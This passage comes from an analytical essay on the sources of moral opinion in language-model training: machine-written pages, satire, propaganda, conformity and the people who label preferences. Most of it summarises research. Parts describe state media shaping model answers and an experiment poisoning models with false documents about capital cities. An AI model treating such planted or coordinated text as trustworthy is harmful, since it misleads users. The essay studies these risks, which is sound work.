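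Other estimates measure different things. In August 2026, Pew Research Center reported the share of English pages that a single detector flagged as machine-written in random samples from Common Crawl, without correcting for the detector's errors. Graphite, a marketing firm, counts newly published English articles and found that the machine-written share rose sharply, then levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. According to the title of its May 2026 report, AI now writes as many online articles as humans do.

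The machine-written share of all pages can rise even while the machine-written share of new articles holds steady. Suppose that 15% of existing pages are machine-written, and that each year a fifth of all pages are replaced by new ones, half of them machine-written. The overall share rises to 22% after one year and 28% after two. This doesn't explain why Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, but they also counted pages that aren't articles and pages in other languages.

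### From machine-written pages to opinions in a corpus

The 24% figure is for the web, and the share in a corpus could be higher or lower. A corpus that combines many years of crawls contains mostly older pages, which should lower the share. The K2 Team's general web text ends in July 2024, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 7% of .com pages were machine-written early that year. Favouring central sites should also lower the share. Quality filters might raise it, because language models easily produce the tidy prose, headings and lists that some filters score highly. Measuring their effect would require running a detector on a corpus before and after filtering.

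A count of moral opinion also depends on whether the text expresses a person's view. The estimate combines pages that a model wrote entirely with pages that a model only edited. If someone writes down her view of white lies and asks an assistant to correct the grammar, the page still expresses her opinion. If a company generates 10,000 pages of family advice to attract visitors, it adds 10,000 pages to the count without anyone holding the opinions in them. Those opinions come largely from the model that wrote the pages, so training a new model on them would count the older model's training text and preference labels a second time.

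Detectors can flag text written with a language model, but they can't reliably show whether the person supplied the argument and the model the wording, or the other way round. In one collection of 258 essays and scientific texts that people wrote together with a model, the model had typically produced 77% of the words, and the main detector flagged 94% of the texts.

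## Evidence on text its authors do not mean: satire, performance and propaganda

Language models produce opinions that nobody holds, and people also write moral sentences they don't believe, as jokes, in stories, for applause or for pay. A plain count of text gives these sentences the same weight as sincere ones. How much this matters depends partly on whether the author wants readers to notice the insincerity. A satirist leaves clues because the joke fails if everyone takes it literally, while a propagandist has good reason to hide them.

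| Kind of text | Example | What could let a model discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Irony and satire | "Lie to your wife about the money. That always ends well." | Exaggeration, or the name of a comedy site |
| Fiction | A con man in a novel says that only fools tell the truth | The story around the speech |
| Quotation in order to reject | "'White lies are harmless' is what liars tell themselves" | The rest of the sentence |
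| Role-play | A student argues the side a debating club assigned | The rules of the debate, if the page includes them |
| Speech to win approval | Someone who barely cares calls a celebrity's fib unforgivable, because such posts get likes | Very little in a single post |
| Silence or conformity under pressure | An employee who sees no harm in white lies praises the company's rule against them, and a colleague who agrees says nothing | Almost nothing in the post, and silence leaves no text |
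| Paid or state-directed writing | A ministry has newspapers print an article praising an official's honesty | A byline or disclosure, if copies keep it |

Insincere text shifts a count most when it leans one way. Suppose 1,000 people each write one post about white lies, and 400 of them condemn white lies. If one post in 20 on each side is ironic, a reader who takes every post literally will count 410 condemnations, or 41%. If instead a quarter of the 600 defenders condemn white lies in public to stay out of trouble, the share rises to 55%. If half of the defenders post nothing, it rises to about 57%. If everyone posts sincerely but a ministry places 500 extra condemnations in newspapers, it rises to 60%.

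### Irony that readers miss

Most early research on detecting sarcasm relied on hashtags or on the judgment of people who had not written the text. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) instead asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones of their own, explain the sarcasm, and rewrite the sarcastic tweet to say the same thing plainly. After quality checks, the collection had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

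Three other people then judged each tweet in part of the collection. Their majority verdicts had an F-score of 0.616 against the tweeters' own labels. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sarcastic tweets caught with the share of sarcasm verdicts that are correct. The best detection program scored 0.364, although such programs had reached 0.874 on older collections. Calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.30.

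Oprea and Magdy also re-examined an older collection in which readers judged tweets after researchers had removed the authors' sarcasm hashtags. Readers called 58% of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic. Some of those authors may have been talking about sarcasm rather than using it, so the true share of sarcastic tweets that readers missed could be lower.

These programs predate ChatGPT, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *Sarc7* (2025) described language models as generally poor at classifying sarcasm, but it relied on a 2024 study, and models have improved a lot since then. The human score is more lasting evidence. It suggests that a tweet's words are often not enough to tell what its author meant. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) used each author's earlier tweets as context. A corpus that stores each post as a separate document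 usually lacks that history.

The best-known case of a deployed system repeating satire came in May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews, model-written summaries above its search results. Fortune (2024) quoted a summary that a reporter had received, which said that eating the right rocks can be good for you. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* independently confirmed that the summaries recommended eating one to three rocks a day and traced the idea to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. This confirmation was useful because many screenshots circulating at the time were fake.

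Google (2024) said that a geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and that hardly any other page addressed the question. It also acknowledged that some summaries had drawn on sarcastic or trolling forum posts, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. It then limited the use of satire, humour and user-written content in the summaries.

AI Overviews look up web pages to answer a question, so the rocks answer doesn't show what the model had learned in training. But republication had removed the best clue that the text was satire, the newspaper's name, and the same copy could easily enter a training corpus. The error also depended on a lack of serious text on the subject. For white lies, sincere writing probably far outnumbers jokes. Satire might supply much of the text on a question that nobody bothers to argue about, such as whether poor families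 should sell their babies as food. Jonathan Swift's essay on that subject, however, is accompanied by three centuries of commentary explaining that it is satire.

### Quotation, fiction and role-play

People who argue against a view usually have to state it first. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could recognise when a writer was only mentioning a view. They paired hateful or false statements with replies rejecting them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It mistook use for mention about 4% of the time.

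These mistakes affected other tasks. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 to detect hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had misread and 5% of those it had read correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. A developer who used a classifier like this to clean a corpus would delete some objections to hateful or false statements along with the statements themselves.

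In pretraining, a rejection helps most when it comes before the quotation. The opening words "It's a myth that" give the model a cue that a false claim is coming. The model can't use a rejection three paragraphs later to predict the quoted words, although it still learns from the rejection itself.

Fiction and role-play often come with strong clues that the writer does not mean the words. A novel usually describes its villain before and after the villain speaks, and a debate page may name the assigned side. Those clues disappear if a fan site lists the villain's best lines without the plot, or if training splits a long book into pieces and one begins with the villain's speech.

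### Outrage for an audience

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an analysis of Twitter debates in which each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. At that rate, three such words would raise them by about 73%. Authors therefore have an incentive to write in moral terms, regardless of what they feel.

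*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues) examines whether likes and shares encourage people to express moral outrage. The study used a trained classifier to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Users with more ideologically extreme contacts also expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for the users' own ideology. These results are correlational, and angry people may choose angrier contacts.

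Two experiments, each with 120 people, give causal evidence. Participants read 12 tweets from a simulated network and then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes. At first, participants who had read a mostly outraged feed favoured outraged tweets by odds of about five to one, while those who had read a neutral feed favoured neutral tweets. Both groups chose outrage more often as they received likes. In the second experiment, likes went to tweets that matched the feed's tone, and people with a neutral feed learned to post more neutral tweets.

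Participants chose among other people's tweets in order to win likes, so the experiments can't show how often people post for approval in ordinary life. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* gives broader evidence that rewards affect posting. It found a pattern typical of reward learning in four large online datasets. In an experiment, changing the rate of rewards also changed how long people waited before posting.

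People may still mean what they post for likes. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged people within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked them to rate the outrage they had felt on a seven-point scale. In all three field studies, strangers who read the tweets rated the authors' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the authors did. Their ratings of the authors' happiness showed no such gap.

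Readers may have imagined some of the anger, or authors may have written more angrily than they felt. Either way, the author can still be on the side the tweet suggests. Exaggeration therefore distorts estimates of how strongly people condemn an act more than estimates of how many condemn it.

### Silence and conformity under pressure

The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that people deciding what to say in public consider how they might affect the outcome, how others will reward or punish them, and how uncomfortable it would be to hide what they think. One person rarely changes the outcome, so people often just weigh the last two against each other.

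Kuran's model gives each person a threshold, the amount of public support a view must have before that person will voice it. Suppose ten colleagues all privately see no harm in white lies, but their employer condemns them. One colleague will defend white lies regardless of what others do. Two will do so once two others have, and the remaining seven have thresholds of three, four and so on up to nine. Only the first person speaks. Now suppose one of the two colleagues with a threshold of two becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other person to have spoken. That colleague speaks, which brings in the next, and eventually all ten defend white lies in public. Open support goes from 10% to 100% although nobody's opinion of lying has changed. Kuran used such cascades to explain why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

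A corpus collected before the cascade would contain mostly praise for the employer's rule. Better detection of tone would not help, since someone who wants to avoid suspicion writes what a believer would write. Researchers need evidence from outside the text, such as anonymous surveys. Joseph and colleagues found that people's tweets looked more liberal than their survey answers. Preference falsification could explain this, but so could other factors, including annotators' errors.

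Pressure can also change what people believe. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* describes a theory in which people repeat opinions that others reward. If they come to hold those opinions, statements they first made to conform become sincere expressions of their views. Kuran added that people who hide an opinion also hide their reasons for it, so others may never hear the case against the official view.

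### State-coordinated text in a Chinese corpus

A government that controls the press can write articles, have newspapers print them as ordinary news, and censor replies. The most detailed evidence that this affects language models comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six studies, five of them on China.

The first study used 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers searched for text overlapping with these articles in about 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. An article and a document counted as a match if the similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. With 1,000 distinct sequences each,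 they would match by sharing 200.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24.0% matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The 3.1 million matches are about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that figure compares copied text with pages from a single site. When Waight and colleagues also searched for text that overlapped with Wikipedia articles, state-coordinated text was 12 times as common.

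Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so removing official sites from a corpus would leave most of them in. The study is descriptive, and a match doesn't prove that a page endorses the text, since some pages may quote it to criticise it. But the search also missed text that officials influenced without scripting it.

The second study looked for traces of state-coordinated text in the output of commercial models, whose corpora are private. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and checked whether the models could complete the phrase. The models closely reproduced between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The phrases were therefore probably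 in the models' training data. This memorisation doesn't show that the phrases changed the models' answers to political questions.

### What extra training changed

The third study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or web pages without state-coordinated text. They then gave all the models the same training in following English instructions, and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers to 144 political prompts about China with the original model's answers.

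After retraining on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. This figure compares the two models' answers and doesn't measure how many were favourable in absolute terms.

When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. Further training on 64,000 scripted documents changed the answer to no, with China described as a democratic country. Training on the same amount of other state-controlled news instead also changed the answer to no, but with the system described as a hybrid. After training on ordinary web pages instead, the answer was still yes.

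Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. All three sets of documents made answers more favourable, so part of the effect may come from training on any Chinese text, though the scripted news had the largest effect.

This is good causal evidence for the model Waight and colleagues trained. It is harder to apply to commercial systems, because the model saw the scripted documents last and recent documents tend to have more influence. The experiment also updated the model with a method that takes less compute than full pretraining. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they present the results as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a measurement of what happens in commercial training.

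### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media influence commercial models, questions in Chinese should draw more favourable answers about China than the same questions in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt. For 70 questions about China's politics, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

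Waight and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare more systems. Prompting in Chinese produced the more favourable answer about China 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. For several of the models, answers about Russia and North Korea differed in the same direction.

The fifth study used questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The pattern was the same, so the researchers' own wording is unlikely to have produced it.

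Changing the language of the prompt caused the differences in these two studies, since the questions were otherwise the same. But the studies can't show why language mattered. Sincere Chinese authors may also write more favourably about China than English-speaking authors do, and developers may post-train models differently in each language.

The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Four models answered an average of about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. The relationship held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language.

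This result is correlational. Press freedom is correlated with wealth, political culture and the amount of text online, and any of these could contribute to the result. Low press freedom can also mean propaganda, censorship or frightened citizens, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

The models in the *Nature* paper have largely gone out of use, but Waight and colleagues report new results with current models on a companion website. They also describe a rerun with GPT-5.5 on 38 countries, which found the same relationship, in their Good Authority article *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

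The six studies support one another, and any explanation other than state influence has to account for several different results at once. However, they measured favour towards governments and leaders, not moral judgment in general. A model that praises a ruling party more in one language than in another may give the same advice about white lies in both.

### Publishing aimed at models

State media could get into language models' training text without targeting the models. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets face less financial pressure than independent ones and often leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or try to keep their work out of training data. According to Good Authority, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, but expect governments to try.

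Some observers think this has already begun. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Sadeghi says that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Their intent is hard to verify from the pages they publish, since an outlet trying to rank highly in search results would behave in much the same way.

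Experiments suggest that such a campaign could work on narrow subjects. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. The documents had a much smaller effect on the models' decisions. In a game that used the same facts, they raised the rate of choices based on the false answer by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, compared with matched truthful training.

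### Whether models can learn who is speaking and why

One could reply that models don't have to treat every sentence as its author's sincere view. Predicting text well requires some grasp of who wrote it, and a model that recognises a satirical newspaper or a government mouthpiece could discount text from that source.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that a model can learn more from text marked as reliable. The researchers trained a model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, and on questions and answers about those names. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one used for statements that always agreed with the answers and the other for statements that never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements without questions.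 It learned more from those with the reliable string, although nothing in the new material showed which statements were true.

The effect was small, and in one test the model learned more from statements with a new string than from those with the reliable one. A more serious problem with applying the result to moral opinion is that the model learned to favour the source that helped it predict other text. If hundreds of sites copy a government's article, that article does the same, whether or not anyone believes it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* supports this worry, since its small models did not filter out coherent false rules, and scripted news is unusually coherent.

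Developers can tell a model where each training text came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text during training, which can help a model distinguish a meme about a person from a biography. Users could then steer the model by adding a suitable address to a prompt. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with such labels can make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. Most questions to an assistant are short and don't include an address.

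Models also differ in how they use information about sources. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated reliability increased, the rate at which Gemma followed the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability at similar rates. *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to ignore an unreliable source when summarising two documents, and none fully did so.

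Repetition can override a preference for better sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Most of the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But all 13 switched to a social media user's claim when it appeared twice, even though the same user made it both times. Listing two users above a single copy of the claim had much less effect, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than the number of people making the claim.

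Extra training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79% in one small model while keeping most of its original preferences. The experiments tested facts in a prompt, and learning moral views from a corpus may work differently. A preference for government sources would also protect poorly against state propaganda, and a model could favour non-government sources instead only if it knew where the text came from. The web address would not have revealed the origin of most of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found.

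## Records and experiments on the people who label preferences

Nobody knows who wrote most of the text in a pretraining corpus. Preference labels are easier to trace because a developer usually pays for them and can record who gave each one. Two papers from 2022 describe their labellers in enough detail to show how few people could shape an early assistant.

### The labelling teams of 2022

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The researchers wrote that training had fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group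 of people", mostly the labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A team that split about 84% to 16% on every comparison would have the same rate of agreement. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%. They also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original team did, so the screening test probably made little difference to that result. People who don't work for those vendors might still have judged differently.

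OpenAI's published training formula divides the penalty for each ranking by the number of answer pairs in it, so a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four. But contractors who completed more rankings still had more influence.

Anthropic got most of its labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Bai, Jones and colleagues first invited American workers with the site's "master" qualification, then found that roughly 20 of these workers had produced about 80% of the data (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

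The effective number of voters, which equals 1 divided by the sum of everyone's squared share of the labels, has an upper limit here. If the 20 workers split their 80% equally, each has 4%, and their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. The remaining 20% of the labels adds almost nothing to the sum if a very large number of people share it. So

*n*ₑ ≤ 1 / 0.032 ≈ 31

With 100 other workers sharing the rest equally, the figure is still about 31. It is lower if some of the 20 produced many more labels than others, as they probably did. The group's labels were therefore equivalent to labels from at most about 31 equally weighted people, however many the group produced.

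This limit applies to the stage that Bai and colleagues examined. They later chose a list of "select" workers from the prolific group and hired more people through Upwork, so each person's share of the finished dataset of about 160,000 comparisons may have been different. In a demographic survey of 115 general workers and 28 select ones, 82% of the general group were white, one person was Hispanic and two were 65 or older. None of the select workers was over 54.

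Anthropic's researchers also labelled about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this poor, though they suspected the sample was unusually hard. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers' labels. So some of the disagreement was probably inconsistency that averages out over many labels rather than a stable difference in values.

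### Datasets built for breadth

Later projects recruited far more people and spread the work more evenly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries each aimed to hold six conversations with language models. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The participants included samples of at least 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

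*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. The median person held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. The work was probably spread fairly evenly, because the mean is about 65 comparisons and a few extremely prolific labellers would have raised it well above the median.

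| | People | Where they came from | Spread of the work | Share of data in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | Two vendors, after a screening test | At most 40 effective labellers | over 96% of prompts |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | roughly 20 gave 80% at one stage | US workers on MTurk, later Upwork too | At most about 31 effective labellers at that stage | 100% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | The research platform Prolific | Quota of six conversations each | about 99% |
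| Community Alignment | 3,603 | A data-labelling platform, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Median of 26 conversations each | 34% |

Even datasets as broad as PRISM and Community Alignment leave people out. PRISM required English, and its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only 2,215 Community Alignment participants belong to the subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

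Most of these datasets also don't show how much people disagree about any single question. Anthropic's data and PRISM have only one labeller per prompt. In PRISM, people also chose their own subjects, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from anywhere else, so they supplied more than their share of the judgments on it. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same answers.

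### How much people disagree

Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models in PRISM depended on who rated them. One model fell four places among American participants, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Even 100 people drawn at random from the whole dataset gave a noisy ranking, with the top ten models hard to separate, and an effective number of 31 people would give a noisier one.

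They then simulated small groups choosing a model for everyone. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well that choice suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white Americans made choices that suited the American sample better overall but suited its non-white members worse.

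Participants in the American sample saw up to four answers at a time, and even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. Many of those conversations concerned values or controversies because the researchers had asked for those topics, so participants might agree more about answers to everyday requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested everyday requests by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries as their dataset. Each person saw 20 prompts, on subjects such as travel and writing help, and chose among answers that expressed different values. The researchers scored the choices on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from physical and economic security to individual self-expression. In every country the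 average was near the middle of both scales, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

The 21 language models in the same study varied much less. Their answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. This affects labels because the candidate answers usually come from language models. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. A labeller who would comfort a grieving friend by talking about faith may have to choose among four secular answers, and the label will then look like support for secular advice. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and they used this method to build their dataset.

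### What is public about current labelling

Much less is known about the labellers behind leading models in 2025 and 2026. The most detailed account comes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A developer contracts with a vendor, and the two agree on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. A small contract might cost $500,000.

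Lambert's list of open questions for the field includes who does the labelling and whether the workforce stays diverse. Calculating the effective number of workers would require knowing how many labels each worker gave, which a vendor could report without naming anyone. A total headcount would not be enough, since Anthropic's early data could have come from 50 workers or 500 and still have had an effective number of about 31.

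### Whose opinion the instructions ask for

Lambert asks whether professional labellers who receive a set of preferences follow those instructions or their own values, and leaves the question open.

Common quality checks push labellers towards their employer's view. Bai and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which researchers label a small set of examples and treat those "golden" labels as the truth. Labellers then have an incentive to match the researchers' labels, and newcomers to match experienced colleagues. Rewarding agreement makes sense when labellers are checking for factual errors, but much less when they are judging whether a white lie is acceptable.

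Anthropic found these checks hard to apply to open-ended conversations and largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It chose its select workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. But it told all of them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The instruction was about the assistant's own honesty, though a worker could easily have applied it to advice on what to say about a sister's ugly sweater. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with the select workers as a group, so those workers' later labels were not fully independent.

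In the half of the task that dealt with harm, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful of two answers. Training treated the other answer as the preferred one. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of these "preferred" answers and sorted them:

- 43.7% were harmful themselves, and had only been less bad than the alternative.
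- 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a repetition of the question.
- 11.8% were refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful.

A worker who marked the cruder of two racist jokes as worse had not approved of the other. The reward model uses only the comparison, so the labels may still have been useful for training it. But anyone who reads the preferred answers as a list of things people endorse will be badly misled.

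### Pay, speed and strain

Participants in PRISM earned £9 an hour, and Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 depending on country and education. Neither study tested whether pay changed participants' judgments. The form of payment may matter as much as the amount. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on MTurk, where they paid by the task. MTurk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the final datasets, so fast workers' views had more weight in the data.

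Careless labels are hard to identify from how quickly people answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that quick answers often indicate strong preferences, but also depend on the person and the difficulty of the text. Someone who instantly picks the tactful, truthful answer may feel strongly about honesty or may just want to finish.

Tiredness and distress could push many labellers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. If 20% of labels come from strained workers, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share of labels rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15). Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove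 this increase.

Shared conditions would also make the count less precise. If workers are in equal groups of *n*, and the answers of any two people in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent workers is the headcount divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. A workforce of 1,000 in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, would give a count about as precise as one from 48 independent people, even if everyone did the same amount of work.

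These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published a measurement of the correlation among preference labellers. The paper is a proposal with no new data. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material all day, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank answers is limited. They suggest checking whether labellers prefer comforting answers more as they see more distressing prompts. Only developers and vendors have the records needed to check this.

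### Opinions that people form on the spot

A labeller who works honestly may still have no opinion to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have never thought about, and that many give a different answer a few months later. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for such answers before deciding how to combine labels. They propose repeating some questions, varying the wording and order, and giving less weight to answers that change for no good reason.

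They also found evidence of the problem in PRISM, where they looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. One participant scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

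The researchers classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They attributed 57% to people having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 32% to preferences people had constructed on the spot, as with the role model. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to all labels. All but one of the examples could also reflect people using the slider imprecisely, and asking them to choose between two answers might give more consistent results.

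For the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases, though this result is based on only three pairs of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

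Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the result towards permissiveness. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes. Still, the reversals show that deciding whose answers are reliable enough to keep can change a moral verdict. Personal traits, including demographics and ideology, explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a rule that removes inconsistent raters would not obviously exclude one group. But it would discard people's votes because their views are unsettled, and unsettled views may be reasonable on a hard moral question.

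### More than one acceptable answer

Some labellers may have a clear opinion that a forced choice can't record. A person might think it fine to praise the sweater and equally fine to tell the truth kindly. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, many about situations where religion or custom might matter. On 79% of the prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three people, though not necessarily the same two for each answer.

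Chua and colleagues describe the runners-up as a hidden consensus that is lost when only one winner is chosen. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer independently with that probability, an answer would have won majority approval 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had more than one such answer. The actual share was 79%, about what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that groups of people shared a view of particular answers.

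This objection doesn't affect the study's more basic finding that people accepted nearly two answers out of three, which a label recording only one winner would have hidden. Anthropic's method deliberately removed some of this information by keeping a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Workers who barely cared about the difference weren't counted, much as people with mild opinions aren't on social media.

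### Labels made by models

Many preference labels now come from a model. According to Lambert, models replaced people for most example answers, but the shift is less clear-cut for preference labels. Academic studies find that models' labels work about as well as people's, while leading developers still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. Some developers use both, as NVIDIA did when it combined human labels from Scale AI with models' judgments. There are no public figures on the share of preference labels behind the leading assistants that come from models.

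In the open project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba labeled pairs of answers for a set of reward models. The language models received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight examples that already had labels. This way, a few human judgments can influence a very large number of machine-made ones.

Preference labels made by a model carry views from that model's own training text and labels, as machine-written pages do. But the model's instructions can outweigh both. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to pick whichever of two answers better fitted a value they named. Its choices matched labels made by hand in 86% of cases for secular versus traditional values, and in 78% for self-expression versus security. The same model could supply labels that favour religion or oppose it, depending on its instructions.

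Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while models' labels are consistent but biased. One known bias is that models tend to rate their own answers too highly. A single model also repeats its errors, so they don't average out over a hundred thousand labels, and those labels don't amount to a hundred thousand separate opinions. Using several models helps less than it seems to if they were trained on similar text.

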